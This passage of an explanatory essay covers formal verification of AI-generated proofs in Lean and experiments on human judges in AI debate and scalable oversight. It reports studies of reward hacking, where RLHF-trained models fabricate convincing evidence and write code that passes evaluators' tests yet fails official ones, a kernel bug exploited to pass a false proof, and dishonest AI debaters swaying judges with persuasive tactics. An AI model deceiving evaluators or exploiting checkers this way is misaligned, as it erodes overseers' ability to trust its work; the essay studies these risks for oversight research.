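In January 2003, Hales had announced that he and his colleagues would settle the matter another way, by writing a formal proof, in which a computer checks every step down to the basic rules of logic. They finished in 2014. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026), he estimates that the project took 20 work-years and produced about 500,000 lines. According to *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015), a computer can check the main statement, which reduces the conjecture to three large computations,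 in about five hours. Checking the difficult inequalities took about 5,000 processor-hours.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

AI systems have since made the shortage of referees much worse. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematical problems. A referee who spent one week on each manuscript would need almost 14 years, and the referees of the Kepler proof needed far longer than a week.

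OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two used a construction that depended on that argument. Someone who checked only the reasoning in those two could have found nothing wrong. The withdrawals can't be used to estimate an error rate for the collection, because nobody could have reviewed all of it in a day.

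None of the three withdrawn papers came with a formal proof. About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with some code in Lean, now the most popular language for formal proofs among mathematicians. But Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, warns that this does not make all of those papers correct. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. Anyone relying on the code therefore has to check which claim it proves.

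### How a computer checks a proof

Suppose someone wants to prove that every multiple of 4 is even. In an ordinary proof they might call this obvious, but in Lean they have to take a number n that equals 4 times some whole number k, show that n equals 2 times 2k, and apply the definition of an even number. Each step must follow from a rule of logic, a definition or a theorem that Lean has already checked. Software can fill in routine steps, but Lean checks those in the same way. Authors can also leave a gap by writing "sorry", which lets unfinished work compile, but Lean tracks which theorems depend on the gap.

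A small program called the kernel does the final checking. It applies the same rules to every step and needs no explanation of why the proof works or how its author found it. A person's occasional mistakes add up over a long proof, but if the kernel is sound, the proof's length affects only how much time and memory the check takes.

Computer memory can still be an obstacle. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had produced in 11 days. When the Xena post's author tried to compile it, his computer ran out of memory. He declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

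A kernel rejects many more good proofs than a human expert does, because it refuses any proof with a gap, even one that every specialist could fill in seconds. Such a refusal doesn't show that the theorem is false. Until recently, filling these gaps took so much labor that few mathematicians tried. Now that AI can do most of this work, they can ask for a formal proof far more often.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

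The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function, a function of complex numbers closely connected to the distribution of primes. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part ½. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files.

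At 200 lines an hour, one person would need 85,000 hours to read it, or more than 40 years of full-time work. Computers took much less time. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one checker accepted the exported proof in about 28 minutes and another in just over three. The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts vet what goes into it.)

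They checked four things. The formal statement had to express the Riemann hypothesis. The code had to compile, which dozens of people confirmed. The theorem at the end of the code had to match the one in Mathlib exactly, and two independent tools compared them. Finally, several checkers written in different programming languages had to accept the proof. The checkers examined an exported version with no executable code, so that nothing hidden in the original files could interfere.

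On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all six kernels in his test accepted it. It is more than 200 times shorter than the first proof, so a proof's length can be a very poor measure of how much reasoning its conclusion requires. A person reading 200 lines an hour could finish the new version in about ten weeks, but understanding such dense code would probably take much longer.

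Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has also been writing an account of the original proof for human readers, with the help of several AI systems. His 265-page draft of November 22 reduced the central inequality to 13 simpler hypotheses but did not yet prove any of them outright. So mathematicians knew the theorem was true before they had a complete explanation they could read. The formal proof is enough for a judge who only has to decide whether to accept an answer, but it may be little help to someone who wants to learn from the argument or apply its ideas elsewhere.

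### Does the formal statement say what people mean?

People still have to decide whether the formal statement means what it is supposed to mean. Xena's example is an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. According to the theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The Lean version looks right but refers to "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, although nobody could prove it.

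A mistake in the other direction is more dangerous, because it can make a statement easier to prove than the intended one. For instance, if the Fermat statement covered only even values of n, the kernel would accept a valid proof of it even though the odd values remained unproved.

The statement of the Riemann hypothesis is unusually easy to check because it is only a few lines long. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) also described it more than a year before anyone had a proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to fit one. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the original code, shows that two files contain the whole claim and the other 175,185 only support it. A reader can ignore the supporting files but still has to check the definitions used in the statement, such as that of the zeta function. The formal statement also excludes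 the point 1, where the function is normally undefined but Mathlib assigns it a value. An expert has to confirm that details like this are harmless.

Other statements depend on far more definitions. In 2026, the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of them from a library that AI wrote. The Xena post says its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the list. He considered the proof itself the strongest evidence that the statement was right. This makes sense for a classification, because leaving out a group or defining it wrongly would probably make the theorem false. But the proof would not reveal a mistake that made the theorem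 easier to prove.

Checking 5,600 lines is much easier than checking a whole proof, but reviewers can still miss errors. The problem would grow if AI systems built large libraries faster than people could check the definitions. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are generally optimistic about AI in mathematics but warn against formalizing everything as fast as possible. They write that formalizing mathematics badly will at best waste resources and more likely cause lasting damage.

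### A formal proof may differ from the written one

When an AI system produces both a written proof and a formal one, the formal check applies only to the formal proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave a chatbot a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked the chatbot to translate the proof into Lean, it used the correct factorization, and Lean accepted the result. The theorem was true, but a user would have been wrong to take Lean's acceptance as confirmation of the original proof.

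Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. One estimate in the written paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest result in the Lean code requires five and is therefore weaker. Another estimate has a different bound and a different proof in the code. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the main theorem is correct, but they argue that the written proof still needs ordinary review.

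They also argue that faithfully translating mathematical prose into formal language is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result concerns the worst case and doesn't show how often translations fail in practice. Still, an AI system could give a judge a persuasive explanation alongside a formal proof that uses different reasoning. The judge could safely accept the theorem but would have no guarantee about anything else in the explanation.

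### Can the checker be wrong?

A bug in the kernel could let a false proof through. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that Lean accepted. Collatz conjectured that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Kumar's code proved nothing about the conjecture, because it exploited a bug that let someone prove any statement.

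The code also passed a second, independently written checker, nanoda. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that passing both checkers took two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel failed to inspect one part of a certain kind of definition. Nanoda did inspect it, but the version in use was a week old and had a different bug, which its developers had since fixed. The false proof used the part that Lean's kernel skipped to hold the kind of expression that the old version of nanoda wrongly accepted. Like a vote among human judges, independent checkers give much less protection when someone can search for an error that they all miss.

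Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that second checkers add much. He wrote in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case where one had caught a false proof that a kernel had accepted. But according to de Moura's account, published two days later, OpenAI's Daniel Selsam used an AI specialized in cybersecurity to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel after the Collatz incident, and the second checker nanoda caught all of them.

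Lean's developers have since added a checker, con-leche, that comes with a proof of its own soundness (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Claude wrote both the program and the proof under close human supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof. The proof still assumes that standard set theory is consistent, and bugs could remain in the software that turns con-leche's code into a running program. To reduce that risk, the developers translated con-leche into a second programming language and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking method. A bug of this kind that affected con-leche would be unlikely to affect con-ron too.

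Breitner (2026), who supervised the work, writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. The risk may be greater when developers train a model to produce whatever the checker accepts, because a false proof that gets through would earn the same reward as a real one. But a kernel is much easier to defend than a human judge, because when someone finds a bug, developers can fix it and recheck every earlier proof.

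### What cannot be put in this form

A formal proof shows that a conclusion follows from definitions and assumptions, but it can't show that the assumptions are true of the world. An engineer could formally prove that a bridge will carry a given load if its steel has a certain strength, but someone still has to test the steel. A formal proof can establish that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification describes what its users need. Logic alone can't establish whether a drug is safe, what a company's managers knew, or what will happen to house prices next year, because the answers also depend on evidence.

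Some claims also use terms that have no accepted definition. A judge might have to decide whether a summary is misleading, whether a policy is fair, or whether an AI agent did what its user intended. Someone could write a formal definition of "misleading", but the hard part would then be deciding whether the definition was right. Checking formal statements in mathematics raises the same problem, but mathematicians usually agree about what a definition should capture. Even a precise claim may have no proof. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove some statements.

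Formal methods can still help with part of such an argument. An adviser who claims that a transit plan is the cheapest could formally prove that it costs the least among the options, given a table of prices. The judge would then have to assess only the prices, the list of options and the definition of cost. A formal proof would help much less with a question about a character's motives in a short story, because most of the work is deciding what the text supports, and the judge would still have to do nearly all of that.

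## How accurate are human judges in AI debates?

Early debate experiments relied on questions about short stories because researchers could know the right answer while hiding the story from the judge. More recent ones have used disputed health claims, unfamiliar technologies and detective puzzles. In most comparisons, people judged more accurately after a debate than after hearing a single adviser. But their accuracy after a debate ranged from about 50 percent, no better than guessing, to almost 90 percent.

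### Stories the judge could not read

The experiments from before 2025 are now mainly of historical interest, because their AI debaters were far weaker than current models. The main ones used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about texts several thousand words long. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave judges 90 seconds to skim a text, plus one or two turns of argument for opposing answers. According to Michael and colleagues, neither one nor two turns made the judges significantly more accurate, and they suggest that the judges may have learned more from skimming the text than from the arguments. The debaters also had little reason to avoid dubious claims, because an opponent had at most one chance to refute them.

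In 2023, Michael and colleagues did not let judges read any of the story. They chose questions that most people had answered wrongly after 45 seconds with the story but everyone had answered correctly with unlimited time. The answer also had to depend on more than a sentence or two of the text. Nineteen people, most of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Debaters could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation, and the software showed the judge which quotations were genuine. Judges could ask questions and decide when to end the debate, but they lost points for each extra round.

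The judges chose the right answer in 84 percent of 154 debates and 74 percent of 96 consultancies. The best possible score was probably about 92.5 percent, because some questions were ambiguous or had a wrong answer marked as correct. The difference between debate and consultancy was only just statistically significant, and the researchers added consultancy partway through, when the mix of participants had changed. Even so, the mistakes suggest that an opponent helps. When a consultant argued for the wrong answer, judges accepted it 40 percent of the time. In about half of all failed consultancies, the judge never got a dishonest consultant to reveal key evidence that an opponent could have supplied in a debate.

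In 46 percent of the wrong verdicts in debates, the honest debater had not used important evidence. In 38 percent, the honest debater had made a clear argument and the judge had missed it, even though a session averaged only about 1,000 words. In 25 percent, the judge had stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other. These groups overlap. Judges differed in skill, and each judge in the better half was right in at least 90 percent of their debates.

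When the AI model GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78 percent of AI debates and 80 percent of AI consultancies. GPT-4 argued so badly for wrong answers that judges were right more often when it argued for a wrong answer (87 percent) than when it argued for the right one (74 percent). It also kept repeating itself, and the judge had already seen 35 percent of the text it quoted in debates.

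Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got much better results with AI debaters. They used a later model, GPT-4-Turbo, to write 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the most persuasive one. The judges again answered questions about a story they couldn't see, using verified quotations. Each debate had three rounds and a 900-word limit. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time after a debate, 78 percent after a consultancy, and 60 percent when they saw only the question and the two answers.

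The 88 percent figure describes selected judges who had practiced the task and were better prepared than ordinary online participants. Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people, trained them, and kept 21 after a test phase. To avoid simply selecting people who got the answers right, they looked at how well the judges agreed with each other and explained their decisions.

### Disputed claims about COVID-19

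Judges in the hidden-story experiments had almost no prior opinion about the answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) instead used a subject on which many people have strong views, COVID-19. The study selected 68 American judges from 650 candidates. Half of the judges held mainstream views on COVID-19 and half held skeptical ones. They had to decide whether specific claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne particles than surgical masks. Experts had already checked the claims against scientific papers.

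Each judge gave an initial verdict, then either followed a debate between two copies of GPT-4o or questioned a single GPT-4o consultant. The AI systems had relevant sources to cite, and the judge could ask questions in each of the three rounds. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64% → 71% | 63% → 56% |
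| Skeptical views | 62% → 69% | 59% → 64% |
| All | 63% → 70% | 61% → 60% |

Debate improved accuracy by about seven points in both groups. Its ten-point advantage over consultancy came mostly from the mainstream judges, whose accuracy fell when they had only one adviser. Among skeptical judges, the final scores for debate and consultancy did not differ significantly.

In consultancy, judges accepted wrong answers much more often than they rejected right ones, a difference that the overall score does not show. The session counts imply that judges sided with the adviser about 63 percent of the time when the adviser was wrong, and rejected the adviser's answer about 16 percent of the time when it was right. Judges changed their minds in about half of the 140 sessions in which they began with the right verdict and the adviser argued for the wrong one.

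Debate also made the judges' confidence more realistic than consultancy did, though it remained a poor guide. Rahman and colleagues measured it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better. The score was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who always said "50 percent" would score 0.25, so the judges did only slightly better than that after debate and worse after consultancy.

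### Unfamiliar science and technology

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested 507 people on ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. The subjects included mirror molecules, exascale computers and lab-grown embryo models. For each question, participants chose between a true statement and a false one. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an AI model from Anthropic, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words.

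One question was about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The honest debater argued that the United States had banned them and so restricted a working industry, and pointed to Concorde, which entered service in 1976. The dishonest debater replied that nobody had built a reliable supersonic airliner, and that a government cannot ban something that doesn't exist. Participants could not look anything up, and they did not have the verified quotations that judges had in the hidden-story experiments, so somebody who had never heard of Concorde had to decide which debater to believe.

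Among the 92 people who answered the same question before and after a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Of the 54 who started out wrong, 19 switched to the right answer, while only 4 of the 38 who started out right switched to the wrong one, so random changes of mind are unlikely to explain the rise. Among the 80 people who questioned a consultant instead, accuracy went from 51 to 49 percent, but average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

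The final 57.6 percent is not far above guessing. With 92 people, chance would produce a score at least that far from 50 percent about one time in six. The gap between the final scores for debate and consultancy could also be due to chance, partly because it is small, and the debate group's starting score, ten points lower, helped keep it small. However, two further groups read debates of the same kind before discussing them. Counting all 324 people, accuracy rose from 48 to 59 percent, a gain that chance would very rarely produce. The debates therefore seem to have helped, but people were still wrong about four times in ten after reading them.

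In 2018, Irving and colleagues wondered whether any reply could persuade a judge who already believed a false claim. Carro and colleagues provide a partial answer. They first asked participants for their general view of each subject, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist at all. Among those whose general view was wrong, the debate raised accuracy on the specific question from 20 to 44 percent. As a group, they still chose the false statement more often than the true one.

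The researchers also tested whether a debate on one question teaches people enough to answer related ones. They had 89 people read a debate and then answer a different question on the same subject. These people were right 58 percent of the time, almost the same rate as people who answered the debated question, but the result was not significantly better than chance. If judges can't apply what they learn from one debate to related questions, each answer an AI system gives may need its own debate.

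Carro and colleagues describe the task as structurally simple, because the difficulty came from unfamiliar content and not from reasoning through many steps. In that way it was easier than the tasks scalable oversight is meant for. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and did not ask specialists to verify them, so a few may be wrong.

### Panels of human judges

Several people judging the same debate might do better than one. To estimate this, Carro and colleagues took 216 people who had judged alone and afterwards sorted them into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. The members never met. The majority was right in 43 percent of groups before the debate and 62.5 percent after it. Giving more weight to more confident people raised these figures to 45.8 and 65.3 percent.

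Most of this improvement appears to come from the debates, not from voting. If three independent judges are each right 59 percent of the time, their majority would be right about 63 percent of the time, almost exactly what the panels achieved. Weighting votes by confidence gave the right answer in only two more groups. A panel would need about 55 such judges for its majority to be right 90 percent of the time, even if their mistakes were independent.

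Discussion didn't help either. After reading a debate, 127 people talked it over in small online groups for three to ten minutes, and their accuracy went from 63 to 62 percent. Another 105 people each talked with two AI models, which the researchers assigned to argue for opposite statements. Their accuracy rose from 54 to 57 percent, which was not a significant change.

The Jubilee Line jurors said that discussion had helped them, but they had months to find out which of them understood the evidence. The people in these chats were strangers with no special knowledge of the subject, and they had all read the same few hundred words, so they may have had little to teach each other. A panel that included a specialist would be a better test of whether discussion can improve judgments of AI arguments.

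### Persuasive tactics in detective debates

If judges respond to the style of an argument, debaters can gain votes without better evidence. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, using four detective stories whose culprits were known. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The researchers chose the innocent suspect with the highest number of "guilty" votes minus "innocent" votes from readers. Both debaters could use any facts in the story but could not invent any. Participants read only the debate, which had three turns per side, and then decided who was guilty.

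The researchers wrote one ordinary debate for each story and 64 altered ones, in which one side used a persuasive tactic. The tactics were extra length, technical-sounding jargon, anchoring (keeping the judge's attention on an early point) and logical fallacies. The honest side used each tactic in half of the debates that included it, and the dishonest side used it in the other half, so the researchers could separate the effect of a tactic from the effect of being right.

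Across the 369 participants, the tactics moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them (95 percent confidence interval: 2.9 to 14.2 points). The estimates for individual tactics were 11.1 points for length, 9.2 for anchoring, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies. No single tactic had a statistically significant effect, since only about 75 people saw each one. The estimates are also too uncertain to show whether some tactics work better than others.

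The overall result of 8.6 points depends mainly on comparing altered debates with each other. Participants chose the first speaker 67 percent of the time when that speaker used a tactic and 50 percent of the time when the opponent did, and the result is half of this gap. In the unaltered debates, 71 percent chose the first speaker, so the study gives no direct sign that a tactic helped the side speaking first. But only 72 people judged unaltered debates, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

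Liu and colleagues also screened the altered debates before showing them to people, and regenerated any that failed. Six AI models judged each debate, which passed only if at least one model changed its verdict toward the side using the tactic and none changed it the other way. Because of this screening, the 8.6 points may overstate the effect of jargon or extra length in ordinary AI writing. The effect could be larger in a system trained to win, though, because training a debater against a judge would also select for effective tactics, probably much more thoroughly.

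The result for length is hard to interpret because the researchers made an argument longer by adding another relevant reason and the facts supporting it. A judge moved by the additional evidence may be reasoning sensibly. The experiment shows that saying more may win votes, but it can't separate the effect of additional words from that of additional evidence. The jargon condition avoids this problem because the technical terms added no evidence. Its estimate is consistent with the finding by Cooper and colleagues that jurors rely on an expert's credentials when testimony is technical, but it is also consistent with jargon having no effect.

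Even without any tactics, the judges did no better than guessing, identifying the culprit in about 51 percent of the unaltered debates. The researchers had deliberately picked a plausible innocent suspect, so the two sides may have seemed almost equally convincing to a reader who had not seen the story. People this unsure are probably easier to sway than people with clear evidence, so the 8.6 points may not carry over to questions where the honest side has a much stronger case.

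Participants were right 63 percent of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an advantage of speaking first. But the honest side spoke first in every debate about two of the stories and second in every debate about the other two, so the first two stories may have been easier. Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by showing the same debate in both orders.

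One of the stories shows how a judge can be given the decisive clue and still overlook it. A diamond necklace disappears from a bedroom during a party. There are dents in the bedroom carpet, and a guest named Fiona wore pointed heels that leave dents. A colonel at the party wore a baggy suit with large pockets. Of the 34 people who explained their verdict by the physical evidence, 29 correctly accused Fiona. Of the 16 who gave other reasons, only 4 did, and many of the rest had focused on the colonel's pockets. Across all four stories, people who cited physical evidence were also more accurate, but most of them had judged the two easier stories. In one of those two, they were slightly less accurate than people who gave other reasons.

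Few participants recognized the debaters' tactics. They reported noticing bias in 55 percent of the altered debates and 49 percent of the unaltered ones. Only 30 percent of those who read an altered debate could say which side had used a tactic, and 11 percent could also name its kind. People who identified the side chose it 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for everyone else. However, the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, and people may be quicker to call an argument biased once they have rejected it. Identifying the side that used a tactic did not make participants more accurate, because the honest side was as likely to use one as the dishonest side.

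These judges' confidence did not predict their accuracy. Those who rated their confidence 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. But in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, people who were at least 75 percent confident after a debate were right about 74 percent of the time. A developer who planned to accept only confident verdicts would need to check that confidence predicts accuracy for the kind of question being judged.

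Liu and colleagues had no consultancy group, so their experiment can't show whether an opponent weakens such tactics. The tactics might have moved verdicts much further if nobody had argued for the other side. The experiment does show that an opponent's replies did not eliminate their effect.

### How long were the debates?

The longest of these debates would fit on a few pages. The table's figure for Liu and colleagues is an estimate based on the minimum time participants had to spend on each turn, which the software calculated at 600 words a minute.

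| Experiment | Length of a debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | about 1,000 words on average | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | at most 900 words | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | three rounds, in sessions of about 11 minutes | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | at most 600 words, in turns of up to 100 | 58% |
| Liu and colleagues, unaltered debates | roughly 610 to 830 words | 51% |

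Even if the judges in the COVID-19 experiment had spent all 11 minutes reading, they would have read fewer than 3,000 words at a typical speed of about 250 words a minute. The Jubilee Line trial, by comparison, lasted almost two years.

Accuracy was highest in the experiments with the longest known transcripts, but this is weak evidence about the effect of length. Those experiments also gave judges verified quotations and used people with practice at the task, while the other three used online participants. The questions differed too, and a question about a story may be easier to settle in 1,000 words than one about American aviation policy.

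Comparisons between debates of different lengths are more informative when the researchers set the number of rounds. Parrish and colleagues tested debates with one and two turns and found no significant benefit from either, but both are very short. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the judge decided when to stop, and debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average. Judges tend to stop once the answer seems clear, so the longer debates were probably about harder questions, and lower accuracy in them would not show that length caused the mistakes. Khan and colleagues kept their main comparison at three rounds and examined other numbers separately. Changing the number of rounds affects how often each side speaks, which is different from how many inferences the answer depends on.

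None of the main comparisons described here varied the number of reasoning steps, so they can't show whether human accuracy in a debate falls gradually as an argument gets longer, collapses at some point, or stays the same because the debaters narrow the dispute. Ought's film-review experiment came closer because it compared arguments of different depths, but its deepest argument trees averaged only about four steps, and it had no live debate. A direct test would need the same judges to evaluate debates on questions with known answers that depend on, say, 5, 50 and 500 equally difficult steps.

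### Why a hidden text is not a long inference

Experimenters can easily give debaters an advantage by hiding a story from the judge. The debaters then know something the judge doesn't, just as a future AI system might know far more than its supervisor. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of advantage is limited, and that their results may not carry over to larger gaps in knowledge or to differences in reasoning ability.

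Much of the difficulty in answering a question about a long text is finding the right passages, and the debaters do that for the judge. In the 2023 experiment, debaters showed judges only 3.5 percent of a story on average, yet judges usually reached the right answer.

A chess position is hard to judge for a different reason. A judge who knows the rules can see every piece on the board, so a debater who quotes the location of a rook tells them nothing new. The judge may still have no idea whether White can force a win in 30 moves. The answer follows from what they can see, but no single fact about the position settles it, and working it out involves a huge number of possible moves and replies.

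Many real questions involve both hidden information and long reasoning. An AI system might claim that a new bridge design is safe, based on measurements the supervisor has never seen and a long calculation the supervisor can't follow. The hidden-story experiments suggest that people can make good use of measurements quoted by a debater, but they provide much less evidence about whether people can judge the calculation. Michael and colleagues looked for obfuscated arguments and found that they were not a significant problem, whereas Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano had encountered them in earlier human debates about physics. Such arguments may have been less of a problem in the story debates because a short quotation could often expose a false claim.

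Some knowledge also can't be quoted. An experienced doctor may recognize an illness from a pattern learned over thousands of patients, without being able to name the two or three facts that identify it. Michael and colleagues list this as an open problem for debate, since AI systems may have a great deal of such knowledge. Even an honest debater might then have no decisive evidence to show the judge.

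More rounds would probably affect the two cases differently. A judge who lacks a text can learn more of it in each round, and a long enough debate would reveal the whole story and remove the debaters' advantage. But when the judge has to follow a long inference, each round may add steps to check while the earlier ones are still in doubt. So even if judges in an experiment with hidden stories became more accurate as debates grew longer, judges of a debate about a calculation might not.

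## Does AI help people find mistakes in long answers, or hide them?

Most of the AI debaters in the experiments with human judges were general-purpose models that nobody had trained to win. Training a model to please a judge can make its wrong answers more convincing, probably more so in long answers, because people check less of them. AI systems can also point out errors, write solutions that are easier to check, or do the judging themselves.

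### Training on human approval

Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the task that the score is supposed to measure. A model that learns from human ratings can do this by giving answers that merely look right. Citations are a simple example. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) explains that the difference between an answer with real sources and one that only looks sourced becomes visible when somebody checks, and the usual ways of collecting human preferences skip that expensive step.

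The best-known experiment on this with human evaluators comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which trained small models, much weaker than today's, on two tasks. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the choice was right. They could consult the passage, but it was about 5,000 tokens (perhaps 3,700 words), so they had time to read only about a fifth of it. In the second task, the model wrote a program, and computing students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it and write their own tests.

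The table shows how often evaluators were wrong before and after the model's training. The reading task appears twice because Wen and colleagues tried two sources of reward. The figures for wrong answers that evaluators accepted cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted | All verdicts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
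| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but evaluators approved their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often. On the reading task, the trained models invented more believable evidence and contradicted themselves less. On the programming task, they wrote more tangled code, so evaluators tested it instead of reading it. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluators wrote but failed almost three-quarters of the official ones.

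In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious faults in how the models had been trained. The training code cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 percent of the reading examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model, which scored the answers during training, was not given the passage at all. The trained model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

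When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages and switched to a newer base model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent and the reward hacking disappeared. It did not return when they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, although that model learned very little. The original result seems to depend on details of the setup. But they reran only one of the three versions and did not repeat the human evaluations, so nobody knows how convincing people would have found the 28 percent of answers that were still wrong.

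According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers defended the limited information as realistic because human evaluators can't read everything either. This only weakly supports the claim that ordinary training misleads people, since a developer would normally try to avoid such faults. But a rater who can't follow most of a very long argument is in much the same position as a reward model that never saw the passage.

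### Do people stop trusting an assistant that is always wrong?

People might protect themselves by learning which AI systems to distrust. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this with students. In their third experiment, each student answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, then received advice on five of them. Some students discussed the questions with an AI model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer, using false information if necessary.

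In the first four conversations, the assistant argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong one every time. In the fifth, it always argued for the wrong answer to a question the student had answered correctly. The researchers chose the question each student had been surest about, and their confidence in these answers averaged 95 percent. The table shows how many students switched to the wrong answer.

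| Feedback after each conversation | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Student learned the correct answer | 67% | 21% |
| No feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, students who had received four wrong answers in a row from the assistant were not significantly harder to persuade than those who had received four right ones. In an earlier experiment that ended with the question each student felt least sure about, the assistant persuaded students about 90 percent of the time, whatever its record.

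The 67 percent figure suggests that it can be dangerous to rely on an expert's past record, which Goldman considered perhaps the best evidence a layperson has. These students learned from feedback that the assistant was reliable, and two-thirds of them then gave up a correct answer they had been sure of. An AI system that was right whenever people could check its answers might similarly mislead them about a long argument they couldn't check.

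The students did resist false claims better when they knew something about the question. In the two earlier experiments, the first conversations covered questions the students felt confident about. In those conversations, the assistant persuaded them 84 percent of the time when it argued for the truth and 57 percent when it argued for a falsehood. This difference vanished on the questions they felt least sure about, and people judging a long technical argument will often be unsure too. But these conversations averaged little more than a minute, and no opponent challenged the assistant.

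### Critiques written by AI

One remedy is to have another AI system list possible errors for the person to check. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticize summaries. People found about 50 percent more flaws when they saw these critiques, according to *FindTheFlaws* (2025). The same research found that larger models were better critics but also wrote answers that were harder to criticize, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes. Better models therefore don't automatically make errors easier to find.

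In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained AI critics to find bugs in code. The critics found more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but they also reported bugs that did not exist. Reviewers who worked with a critic found about as many bugs as the critic alone, with fewer false alarms.

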